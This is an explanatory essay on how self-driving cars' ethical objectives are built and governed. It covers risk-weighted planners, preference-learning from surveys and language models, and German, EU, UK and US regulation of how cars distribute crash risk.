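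One of Geisslinger's own survey questions illustrates the second complaint. In option 1, one person has an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and the other is safe. In option 2, the first person has a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4, and the second has a 20% chance of a harm of 1, the maximum. Multiplying probability by harm gives risks of 0.48 and 0 in option 1, and 0.28 and 0.20 in option 2, so both options total 0.48. Equal treatment favours option 2 because the gap between the two people is smaller, but the worst-off principle favours option 1 because nobody can suffer a harm above 0.6.

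Such conflicts also occur in the simulations. Geisslinger compared the trajectories selected under each principle and found that they usually ended close together, but in some scenarios they were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds.

The Munich group doesn't appear to have published a direct reply. Geisslinger's thesis, submitted two months after the criticism appeared, presents the planner as a first suggestion, not a perfect solution, and leaves the weights to public agreement. He found that some combination of the three principles could explain all nine answers from 81% of his 247 respondents, compared with about 7% for random answers. This suggests that the principles describe how many people think about risk, at least in a sample of mostly young German men. But it doesn't answer the criticism. Weights determine what the planner does when principles conflict, but someone still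 has to explain why equal treatment should count for 12% and not 40%. Geisslinger himself points out that averaging people's answers produces a compromise, not a consensus.

A weighted sum with disputed weights may still be better than the alternatives. A planner built on a single principle avoids conflicts only by leaving out the other considerations. On these results, the simplest defensible choice would be to minimise total risk under a strict limit, and to add other principles only where someone can say what they are meant to correct.

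### Risk from the other side

Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that the Munich planner estimates everybody's risk from the car's point of view. If the car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and then cuts in front, it calculates a low risk because its own next move is already planned. The other driver doesn't know the plan and may brake or swerve in surprise. They also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly each side would be hurt. That seems unfair, since the planner's harm formula gives the cyclist and the car very different results, but they are right that it overlooks the other driver's uncertainty.

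Their own planner therefore calculates two risks for each possible collision. One reflects the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the other reflects that road user's uncertainty about the car. The planner can then minimise any of three costs:

- the self-regarding cost, which averages the risks from the car's side
- the other-regarding cost, which averages the risks from the other road users' side
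- the collective cost, which is the mean of the two

Each version also penalises straying from the planned route and speed. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran all three in 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merged and 65 from recorded traffic on an American motorway. They repeated the other-regarding and collective runs with low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car.

Compared with the self-regarding version, the collective version increased the risk to the car by between 7.5% and 8.7% and reduced the risk to every other road user by between 8.4% and 22.3%. Those percentages have different bases, so they don't show that the total fell, but the collective cost, compared directly, was as low or lower in every case. The car lost little progress, travelling about 1% less far than the self-regarding car at the T-junctions, where the other-regarding car travelled up to 11% less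 far.

Complete selflessness also gave the worst total. Compared with the collective version, it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making other people much safer. At one junction, the self-regarding car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two versions waited. When merging, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap if the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and joined behind them.

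Several assumptions limit what these figures mean. As in the Munich tests, the other vehicles never react. No established model can estimate how uncertain a particular driver is about a self-driving car, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set the three levels by hand and applied the same level to every driver in a scenario. They also assumed that other drivers' best guess about the car's path is always correct and that only their confidence varies. They calculated severity from kinetic energy and applied the change of viewpoint only partly to speed. The 22% reduction is therefore in estimated risk as seen from the other vehicles, and is not a forecast of 22% fewer injuries.

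If the result holds in real traffic, it makes the passenger dilemma easier to resolve. People who would refuse to buy a car that might sacrifice them could well accept an 8% increase in a very small risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite research by Krügel and Uhl (2024) in which human drivers also took on some risk to benefit others.

### Ethical risk as a constraint

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, apply the Munich formulas to a car that learns by trial and error. Instead of adding ethical risk to the reward, they put it in a constraint. The car earns reward for speed, progress and arriving, while a separate cost combines average risk, inequality and greatest harm. Training has to keep the expected total of that cost, D, under a limit, η (eta). In simplified form, the algorithm solves

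$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[\,J(\pi)-\lambda\,(D(\pi)-\eta)\,\big]$$

J is the expected reward of the policy π. The multiplier λ (lambda) rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. It acts as a weight, but the algorithm adjusts it during training, so the designer chooses how much risk to allow instead of how heavily to weight it.

Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo's cars and tested it on 75 others. They also trained a self-regarding version, whose cost covered only the risk to the car. Without any risk cost, a similar system produced a risk of 0.082 for the car and 0.398 for other road users. The constrained versions did much better:

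| Cost limit | Car's risk, self-regarding | Car's risk, ethical | Others' risk, self-regarding | Others' risk, ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.157 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.099 |

At the two stricter limits, the ethical car was safer for its own passengers than the one that considered nobody else. Li and Okhrin take this as a sign that cooperative driving benefits everyone, but it may also result from how they set up the comparison. A constraint gives the car no reason to reduce risk once it is under the limit, and the ethical cost includes more terms, so the same limit is probably stricter for the ethical car. The differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. In the Munich tests, where the planners minimised risk directly, protecting outsiders did increase the risk to passengers.

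The system sensibly stayed back behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the version without a risk cost tried to squeeze past. But it had some help in learning to do so, because Li and Okhrin calculated the danger to pedestrians and cyclists during training from the paths those people actually took, with some random error added, whereas a car on the road has to predict those paths.

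The reward contains another judgement about who deserves protection. The penalty is 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a vulnerable road user, the same as for leaving the road. Li and Okhrin give no reason for this ratio. On the penalties alone, the car would score better by taking a chance of up to 67% of hitting a cyclist than by certainly hitting another vehicle. Either crash also loses the 25 points for arriving, which raises the threshold to about 88%. The reward does little to discourage such a choice, though the constraint should make it less attractive.

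If the extra five points represent the cyclist's fragility, the ratio should change with speed, because the harm formula in Li and Okhrin's own constraint gives a different ratio at every speed. They would also be counting that fragility twice, once in the reward and once in the constraint. If the points represent a moral claim, for example that cyclists bring little danger to the road and gain nothing from the car's journey, they should apply even when both people would be hurt equally badly. That claim is reasonable, but it doesn't support a ratio of 1.5 over 2 or 5. In the two-plan example, a car using a ratio of 1.5 would still choose plan A, which leaves the cyclist with four times the passenger's risk.

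## Can the objective be learned from people's judgements?

Li and Okhrin gave no reason for penalising a crash with a cyclist 1.5 times as heavily as one with another vehicle, and most published weights are no better explained. Some researchers try to replace such guesses with weights calculated from people's judgements. Few people could say how many seconds of delay an extra metre of space beside a cyclist is worth, but most can compare two ways of passing and pick the better one.

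### From choices to scores

A common way to turn such choices into a reward is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives every option a score, R, and assumes that the chance of somebody preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Here e is the constant 2.718. Suppose 75% of people prefer waiting behind a cyclist to squeezing past, and 90% prefer passing wide to squeezing past. If squeezing past scores 0, the formula gives waiting a score of 1.1 and passing wide a score of 2.2. It then predicts that 75% would prefer passing wide to waiting, even though nobody was asked to compare those two. With more data, a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable.

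These scores measure how reliably people choose one option over another, not how much the difference matters. Suppose 99% of people prefer a smooth stop to a jerky one, and 99% prefer scraping a van to hitting a child. Taken separately, each comparison gives a difference of 4.6 points. A planner that multiplied those points by probabilities would treat a jolt to its passengers as seriously as an injury to a child. To avoid this, researchers would also need to ask about risks, such as whether people would accept a jerky stop to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a child.

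*Discrete choice modelling* uses similar mathematics but calculates each option's score from its attributes, so it can also score options that nobody has compared. Suppose people's choices fit a score of 2 points per metre of gap minus 0.05 points per second of delay. Passing a cyclist with a gap of 1.5 metres and a delay of 3 seconds scores 2.85, while a gap of 1.8 metres and a delay of 20 seconds scores 2.6. The model predicts that 56% of people would choose the narrower gap. The ratio of the weights implies that people would accept up to 40 seconds of delay for an extra metre of gap.

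### A vote among models of voters

A single set of weights hides disagreement. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed that a car should instead act on a vote among models of individual people. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes. They used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 players of the Moral Machine.
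2. Learn a set of weights for each player, covering 23 features such as the number of children in danger and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.
3. Average everybody's weights into one set.
4. In an emergency, score the available options with the average weights and choose the highest.

The car would do this only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do.

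The system averages the voters' models because a car can't run 1.3 million of them in a split second. The averaged model chose the same winner as an estimate of the full vote in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% with ten. Those figures measure agreement with the voters' models, though, not with the voters themselves. Each voter had answered only about 14 questions, fewer than the number of weights in their model. In a simulation with ten features, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% with 100.

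Averaging also assumes that one person's weights are comparable with another's. Suppose two voters favour sparing group A by 0.5 points each and a third favours group B by 2 points. A majority vote would spare A, but the average favours B. In this model, people who answer more consistently get larger weights, so they have more influence than people who find the question hard.

Averaging voters' weights can also make a minority lose every time. If 70% of voters put a weight of 1 on some feature and the other 30% put −1 on it, the average is 0.4, so the majority wins every dilemma decided by that feature rather than 70% of them. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) criticises the voting proposal's method of aggregation. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tries proportional voting rules on the same data, with a model of each country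 as a voter, but warns that its results don't show that such models are fit to automate moral reasoning.

Even when every voter is consistent, the group may not be. Suppose a car can brake, swerve left or swerve right, and three voters rank the options like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Brake | Left | Right |
| Voter 2 | Left | Right | Brake |
| Voter 3 | Right | Brake | Left |

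Two of the three people prefer braking to swerving left, two prefer swerving left to swerving right, and two prefer swerving right to braking. The group's preferences form a cycle, so whatever the car does, a majority would prefer something else. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes would give all three options the same score, just as it would if everyone were indifferent between them.

Points systems have a different fault, which Noothigattu and colleagues illustrate with five options. Half the voters rank them x, u, v, y, w and the other half y, w, x, u, v. With 4 points for first place, 3 for second and so on, x beats y by 6 to 5. But if u and v are removed, y beats x by 3 to 2. A car using this system could switch from x to y because its planner had stopped generating the trajectories u and v, neither of which it would have chosen.

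The averaged model avoids both faults because it gives each option one score, whatever the alternatives are. This makes the car's choices consistent, but it doesn't show that the voters agreed on a ranking.

### Two raters and 200 emergencies

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, used a Bradley-Terry reward to train a policy for emergencies. They wrote 200 scenarios in which braking can't prevent a collision, so the car has to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Each scenario was a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each direction. They labelled each one with the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. That action was staying on course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. They trained the policy on 160 scenarios and kept the other 40 for testing.

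Two people from a college population, neither trained in ethics, chose the more ethical trajectory from each of a series of pairs. The reward learned from their choices made up 70% of the total, and fixed safety terms made up the rest. After two million training steps, the policy agreed with the labels in 42.5% of tests. When the researchers trained the policy on a hand-written reward alone, agreement peaked at 90.3%.

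Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice and inaction to saving the most people, and that the policy learned this faithfully. A technical failure fits the results better, though their explanation is plausible, since people often judge a harmful action more harshly than a harmful failure to act.

The policy trained on human feedback never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, although that was the correct action in half of them. People who admire self-sacrifice or dislike intervening have no obvious reason to object to swerving left but not right. If the test set had the same mix as the whole, 20 of its 40 scenarios called for a left swerve, and the policy got all of those wrong. Its overall score of 42.5% means it got 17 of the other 20 right. Eight of those 20 called for a right swerve, so it must have swerved right correctly in at least five of them. A policy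 that had learned to prefer inaction should have done worse.

Another reason self-sacrifice is an odd explanation is that the labels count only pedestrians. If a car sacrificed its passengers to spare pedestrians, its choices would normally match the labels.

The training record also suggests *overfitting*, where a model learns accidental features of a small dataset instead of the general pattern. The learned reward levelled off while performance on the real objective kept falling. In the caption to that graph, Mbrice and colleagues blame "reward model overfitting to human preference noise", but in their discussion they deny that the behaviour resulted from model failure.

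The raters may still have had the preferences that the paper attributes to them. The simplest check would be to count how often they chose the trajectory with fewer casualties, but the paper doesn't give that number. Another would be to retrain the policy on mirror images of the scenarios, which a moral preference would survive but an arbitrary aversion to the left probably wouldn't. The gap between 42.5% and 90.3% is also hard to interpret, because the higher figure is a peak and can't be a single score on 40 scenarios (36 correct answers would be 90% and 37 would be 92.5%). Mbrice and colleagues also acknowledge that any finding about the raters' morality concerns only two people.

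### Weights from a Dutch university

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, had more participants and published the weights. They recruited 89 people at a university in the Netherlands, most of them students, and used the answers of 87. Each person faced 24 written dilemmas and chose between two actions by the car, or no action. The options varied in six attributes, and the researchers fitted one set of weights for life-threatening dilemmas and another for minor ones:

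| Change in the outcome | Life-threatening | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| One step worse physical harm (death instead of severe injury, or minor injury instead of none) | −1.15 | −1.12 |
| Severe psychological trauma | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Victim not responsible for the danger | −1.90 | −0.72 |
| Victim has lived only a small part of their life | −1.30 | −0.80 |
| Car seriously breaks the law | −1.87 | −0.99 |
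| High environmental damage | −0.60 | −1.00 |

Some of these weights have implications that few people would accept. In a life-threatening dilemma, a serious breach of the law lowers an option's score by 1.87 points, while a death lowers it by 1.15 points more than a severe injury does. If everything else is equal, the car would obey the law and let someone die rather than seriously break the law and leave them severely injured. Yet every participant said physical harm should always count, while only 13% said this of legality and 21% said legality should never count.

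This may be partly a statistical problem. Many of the estimates were so strongly correlated that the effects of different attributes were hard to separate, and Gros and colleagues removed or merged several attributes before testing the model's predictions. The simplified models correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the answers followed a pattern, but it isn't enough to justify using the weights to calculate how many traffic offences are as bad as one death.

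The participants also disagreed with each other, scoring 0.29 for agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gros and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values rather than carelessness, which is reasonable because the participants had passed attention checks. With this much disagreement, an average of their judgements may reflect the views of hardly any of them.

The most important rule in the goal function applies when one option involves at most a minor injury and the other involves a serious injury or death. The car must then choose the less harmful option, whatever else is at stake. Gros and colleagues based this strict priority on a pilot study, not on the fitted weights. In the main experiment they never offered a choice between the two levels of harm, because they expected physical harm to outweigh every other factor. The rule is sensible when outcomes are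 certain, but we can't tell from the participants' choices whether they would apply it to a tiny risk of serious injury.

### Asking a language model

Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they could supply judgements without a new survey. Some researchers already use them to drive. *Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that language-model planners were better than reinforcement-learning systems at avoiding collisions with simulated jaywalkers, and left the jaywalkers more room. In *Jev with Foresight* (2026), a language model predicts how nearby vehicles will move over the next two seconds for each action the car could take. A separate decision model then receives these predictions in words, along with the passenger's command. In designs like these, any leanings the language model picked up in training become part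 of the car's objective.

Researchers have tried to measure those leanings with Moral Machine dilemmas. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested four models, and *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52. Many had more extreme preferences than people do. GPT-4 spared the larger group more than 95% of the time, compared with about 80% for human players. Updates could reverse a preference. One version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash spared pedestrians over passengers about 15% of the time, and a later one did so about 85% of the time. If a carmaker had relied on this model, a routine software update could have changed who bore the danger.

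However, some of these apparent preferences may come from the format of the question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the 2024 test on Meta's Llama 2, but labelled the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". This almost entirely reversed the model's preferences, and nearly all its valid answers were now "(B)". The original test had also distributed the characters' traits unevenly between the two labels, so a tendency to pick one label could look like a moral preference. When Oh and Demberg balanced the traits, some models chose more or less at random on several of them. The 52-model study generated its scenarios by the earlier method, so it may have the same flaw.

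*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) found that language models changed their choices when told to answer as a particular kind of person, and that that person's political orientation made the most difference.

Models can respond differently to a moral dilemma when it is shown as a picture, which is a problem especially for cars with cameras. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, either as text or as an image that included the text. Given text, Llama 3.2 chose to sacrifice ten people to save one about 10% of the time, and to sacrifice one to save ten about 60% of the time. Given images, it chose the sacrifice between 30% and 35% of the time, whatever the numbers of people. The models could read the words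 in the images, and most behaved much as they did with text when they worked from their own written descriptions of the scenes. The images looked like a video game, so real camera footage might have a different effect.

The most useful of these tests for everyday driving involves no deaths. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) asked OpenAI models whether a car should overtake a slow cyclist by crossing a double solid line into an empty lane. Most experts in an earlier study recommended overtaking, although it is illegal. GPT-4.1 stayed behind the cyclist in all 30 runs. The researchers then added 13 considerations to its instructions, including safety, legality, efficiency and fairness, with avoiding physical harm always first. With these instructions, the model overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when it was also told to reason step by step. The added text worked as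 an objective function written in prose, without numerical weights for the considerations.

Suryana and colleagues recovered some of those numbers by fitting a discrete choice model to GPT-4.1's decisions when another car was approaching. A positive weight makes overtaking more likely:

| Change in the situation or instructions | Weight |
|---|---|
| Oncoming car is 8.5 seconds away instead of 1.7 | +3.0 |
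| Another vehicle is waiting behind | +1.3 |
| Passenger is in a hurry | −0.9 |
| Model must keep its explanation short | −4.2 |

The limit on the explanation affected the decision more than the distance of the oncoming car did. Telling the model that the passenger was in a hurry made it less willing to overtake. Removing the limit isn't practical, because the long answers took up to 20 seconds on average and the oncoming car was never more than 8.5 seconds away.

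Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these tests, and some of the faults may have lessened. Yang and colleagues found that the larger of two related models was more consistent between text and pictures. In the 2026 study of model size described in the discussion of Moral Machine preferences, Takemoto found that larger models varied less in how closely they matched human answers. But sensible answers to written dilemmas don't show that a newer model is reliable on the road. A developer would need to vary the wording, labels and images, and check that the car's driving changes only when something relevant does.

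### Choices and considered views

Even a perfect model of people's choices would copy choices that they might not defend. Moral Machine players favoured executives over homeless people when they had to choose, but many asked for equal treatment when they had the option. Gros and colleagues' participants often said it was wrong to favour the young, yet age still influenced their decisions. People's judgements also vary with the format. In *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), the weight people gave to the driver's character, rule-breaking and collisions depended on whether ordinary traffic scenes were presented as text or as audio-visual simulations.

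Noothigattu and colleagues say that their voting system makes "credible" decisions, but *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* objects that a credible decision isn't necessarily an ethical one. Leaving race out of the questions doesn't help, the paper argues, because that is itself an ethical choice by the designers. It argues that the result is neither an accurate picture of people's values nor an application of a moral principle.

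Philosophers have argued about the right principles for centuries without settling them, so Noothigattu and colleagues think society's views are a reasonable substitute if a car needs a rule now. They also expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out when the system combines so many people's judgements. This should work for random mistakes, but averaging won't remove a prejudice that most people share.

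Designers who choose the weights themselves are in no better position, because they also have intuitions and prejudices, and there are fewer people's judgements to average. Nobody consulted the public before deciding that hitting a pole should be penalised half as heavily as hitting a pedestrian. This is a good reply to a designer who privately adjusts the weights until the car drives well, but a weaker one to a designer who publishes an argument for each weight, because other people can then find mistakes in the argument. A weight learned from people's choices comes with no argument, so critics can only examine what it implies.

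That examination could be part of the method. Gros and colleagues plan to show people the decisions that their goal function produces, explain which attributes led to them, and revise the function if people disagree. Someone who learned that their answers put avoiding a traffic offence above saving a life could then change or defend those answers.

Better-informed participants would also help. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, where a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff helped decide where donations should go. Many of them answered up to 100 comparisons each, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. A similar panel for driving could include cyclists, pedestrians and people who use wheelchairs, though somebody would still have to choose its members and write the questions.

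The questions may matter as much as who answers them. Cecchini and colleagues asked 457 professional ethicists about ordinary traffic situations and found they tended to agree, even when they supported different moral theories. If that holds for decisions such as how much room to leave a cyclist, those judgements would be a firmer basis for a learned objective than opinions about whom to kill, and a car would use them on almost every trip.

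## Who has the authority to set the objective?

Somebody needs the authority to put the weights in a driving objective into a car, whether those weights come from an engineer, a survey or a panel of ethicists. For now that is mostly the manufacturer, which has a good practical claim. Its engineers know what the sensors miss, can test a change in simulation before releasing it, and can correct a mistake across the whole fleet. The company is also the party that victims are most likely to sue.

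But the manufacturer sells to passengers, and the cyclists around its cars had no part in choosing that manufacturer. Its choices are also repeated in every car that runs the software, as bidt, a Bavarian research institute, points out. A company can keep the weights in its objective function secret, so the people they disadvantage may never find out.

### A dial for the passenger

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes that passengers should choose, using a dial that runs from altruistic, which favours other people, through impartial to egoistic, which favours the passengers. The best argument for this is that human drivers already have the same freedom. A driver can decide to leave the road rather than hit a child, and nobody makes that decision for them in advance.

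But much of the risk would fall on people who did not set the dial. At the altruistic end, they could include a child in the back seat. Gogoll and Müller argue in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017) that the choice would also leave the passengers themselves worse off, because it creates a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off.

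Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that when every car is impartial, a person's yearly chance of dying is 5 in a million in their own car and another 5 in a million because of other people's cars. An egoistic setting cuts the first figure to 4. If everyone else chooses it, the second rises to 8. The person's total risk, in deaths per million, is then:

| | Others impartial | Others egoistic |
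|---|---|---|
| Own car impartial | 10 | 13 |
| Own car egoistic | 9 | 12 |

Whatever the others do, switching to the egoistic setting lowers a person's own risk by 1. If everyone switches, each person faces a risk of 12 instead of 10, so a law requiring the impartial setting would protect them all. It might still be unpopular, since the people Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed were much less willing to buy a self-driving car under such a law.

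Gogoll and Müller's conclusion depends on the numbers. If universal egoism raised the danger from other cars only from 5 to 5.5, everyone's total would be 9.5 and the compulsory setting would do harm. Geisslinger's simulations give their argument some support. Cars that minimised only their occupants' risk, rather than total risk, did 0.35 less harm to occupants and 0.99 more to everyone else, though these figures come from few crashes. Even so, the argument shows only that people can gain from sharing a setting, not who should write it. It also gives no reason to stop passengers from choosing how gently the car accelerates.

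### Germany's ethics commission

A legislature can bind every company at once, and voters can remove its members. It can write numbers into the objective when the matter is simple. Since 2020, for example, German drivers have had to pass cyclists at a distance of at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. But legislatures work slowly, tend to write in general terms, and may neglect a minority of road users. They often ask experts for help.

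Germany's transport minister appointed the 14 members of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) in 2016. A former constitutional court judge led the group, which included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The president of the national automobile club was a member, but nobody came from an organisation for cyclists or pedestrians.

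Three of its 20 rules deal directly with unavoidable harm:

- Rule 7 gives human life top priority. Cars must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- Rule 8 holds that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question.
- Rule 9 bans distinctions based on personal features, such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also bans offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

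The commission knew that rule 7 could fail, because damage to property can also hurt people. Hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and damaging a power grid could black out a city. The commission adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would work in most cases.

Rule 9 looks contradictory, since reducing the number of injuries seems to require offsetting some victims against others. The commission responds by comparing programming to vaccination. A compulsory vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, so everyone has a reason to accept it. Similarly, a program that reduces every road user's risk equally is in the interest even of those it later harms. But once the potential victims are identifiable, sacrificing one of them treats that person as a mere instrument. Germany's constitutional court applied similar reasoning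 in 2006 to the Aviation Security Act, which would have let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners.

This is a good argument for programs that make everyone safer, but few programs reduce everyone's risk equally. If cars always steer towards the smaller group, a lone cyclist will be in that group far more often than a bus passenger. The cyclist could even be in more danger than if cars ignored group size. The commission did not reach a consensus on numbers either. It thought it reasonable to save as many people as possible when several lives are already in immediate danger, but recommended further study.

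The commission also left its treatment of passengers unresolved. It refused to oblige a car's user to die for others, but it also held that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can either drive over the cliff or risk killing them. The first principle seems to rule out driving over the cliff, but staying on the road seems to violate the second.

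The commission used this example to question whether anyone should settle such a choice in advance. Even if a programmer made the right decision, someone else would still have decided whether the driver dies, and a state that prescribed that decision would be acting paternalistically. This is the strongest objection to a legislature's authority over the choice, and it applies equally to a manufacturer's. But leaving the choice unsettled doesn't return it to the driver, because the car will still act one way or another.

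### Three clauses in a statute

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made part of this binding. A car must have an accident-avoidance system that:

- aims to avoid and reduce harm
- considers the importance of what is at stake when some harm is unavoidable, with human life as the highest priority
- gives no further weight to personal characteristics when danger to human lives is unavoidable

The reasoning in the government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), presents these clauses as a response to the commission, but the clauses omit the commission's ban on offsetting victims and its protection for uninvolved people. The statute also puts only human life at the top, whereas the commission's Rule 7 puts preventing any injury to a person above property. A manufacturer therefore has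 to judge for itself how a broken wrist compares with a destroyed lorry.

The manufacturer also produces much of the evidence that its car complies. It must give the federal motor transport authority a binding declaration that the car meets the requirements. Under the implementing regulation, it also writes the safety concept, analyses the hazards and compiles the catalogue of test scenarios. A separate authority approves the area where the cars may drive, but only if they won't endanger people considerably more than ordinary local traffic does. This condition limits the total danger but doesn't determine who bears it.

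German law gives one kind of decision to a person outside the car. If a broken-down van blocks the lane and the car can get past only by crossing a solid line, the Deutscher Bundestag's bill requires the car to put itself in a safe state and propose a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. The car must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor orders it. This is a sensible way to handle a blocked lane, but it can't help in the last second before a crash.

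The bill also lists 13 kinds of data that the car's keeper must store after events such as crashes, near misses and unplanned swerves. They include speed, position and software version, but not the trajectories that the planner rejected. An investigator could see that a car swerved without learning what harm the planner had predicted if the car stayed in its lane.

### Rules beyond Germany

A fully automated model must meet the European Union's 2022 type-approval rules before it can go on sale. These rules repeat the German ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. They go further by forbidding a car to put the lives of people inside it ahead of the lives of people outside, which would rule out the egoistic end of the dial. They also require the car's avoidance strategy to take account of how vulnerable road users are.

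An expert group had similarly recommended to the European Commission in 2020 that cars should help correct the unequal danger vulnerable road users face. The group doubted that regulators could prescribe the right action in every dilemma, and preferred to judge how cars distribute risk in general.

The United Kingdom plans to set a standard of driving instead. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, and the government published a draft for consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), in June 2026. Cars would have to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Ten principles describe this standard. Under the sixth, cars should minimise risk to everyone while avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under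 the seventh, they should show particular consideration around people such as pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people.

The sixth principle would count against a fleet that halved total deaths while killing more cyclists. It would count less against cars that made passengers 75% safer and cyclists 5% safer, because no group's risk would have increased. The draft doesn't define "disproportionate" or set a numerical target. The government argues that British fleets will be too small for some time to produce statistically meaningful results, and that crash figures would come too late to help it decide whether to authorise a car.

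None of this is in force yet. The consultation ran until September 2026, and the government intends to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). It expects to complete the wider framework in late 2027, according to the summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

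The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same standard. As the British consultation describes it, a manufacturer must monitor its cars in service and present a structured case, with evidence, that they pose no unreasonable risk. In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if adopted. A comparison with good drivers is useful for ordinary decisions, such as how fast to approach a crossing, but it helps little with forced choices between victims, since good drivers have no agreed answer to those.

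American law divides the authority between the federal government and the states. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags, and the federal regulator can investigate defects and order recalls. States write the traffic laws and can restrict driverless cars, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permit. Neither level of government appears to tell companies how to weigh a passenger's risk against a pedestrian's. Companies therefore have more freedom than in Europe to write the objective, but they may later have to defend it to investigators or a jury.

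### Turning the ban on traits into code

The rule against weighing people by their traits is the clearest of these requirements, so it is a good test of whether a legal rule can determine an objective. Suppose a planner scores each trajectory by its expected harm:

$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i\,h_i$$

For each person i, p is the probability that the car hits them, h is how badly they would be hurt, and w is the weight given to that harm. Σ adds up the results for everyone. The ban clearly applies to w, and a programmer can obey it by setting w to 1 for everybody, but a person's age can also affect p and h.

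In a hypothetical case, a car must endanger one of two pedestrians. The younger has a 10% chance of being hit and a 20% chance of dying if hit, so the risk of death is 2%. For the older pedestrian, the chances are 8% and 40%, so the risk is 3.2%. A car that uses these estimates to minimise the risk of death steers towards the younger person. If it ignores age and assumes that both have a 30% chance of dying if hit, it calculates risks of 3% for the younger and 2.4% for the older, so it steers towards the older. This raises the real risk of a death from 2% to 3.2%, and the older person bears that risk.

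The German clause on reducing harm supports using age to predict injury, but the clause on personal characteristics may forbid it. "Weighting" more naturally refers to the value of a life than to a prediction of injury, so the reading that permits this use seems better. But a regulator would have to choose a reading before it could test a car. If inspectors swap the two pedestrians' ages, the car passes when p and h are held fixed but fails when the planner is allowed to recalculate them.

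The ban also leaves unclear how to treat differences it doesn't mention. Being a cyclist isn't a personal characteristic in the way age is, so a higher w for cyclists seems to be allowed, and European rules on vulnerability may encourage it. Wheelchair users are a harder case because they are both a type of road user and people with a particular physical constitution. A car can slow down early for them, in line with the British draft, but giving them a higher w in an unavoidable crash might break the German rule.

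The number of people at risk affects the planner's choice even if nobody decided that it should. If every weight w is 1 and the planner adds up the results, two people count twice as much as one when their risks are equal. A programmer who takes this obvious approach therefore settles the question on which the Ethics Commission could not agree. A planner that considered only the person in most danger would avoid this, but it would treat endangering ten people as no worse than endangering one.

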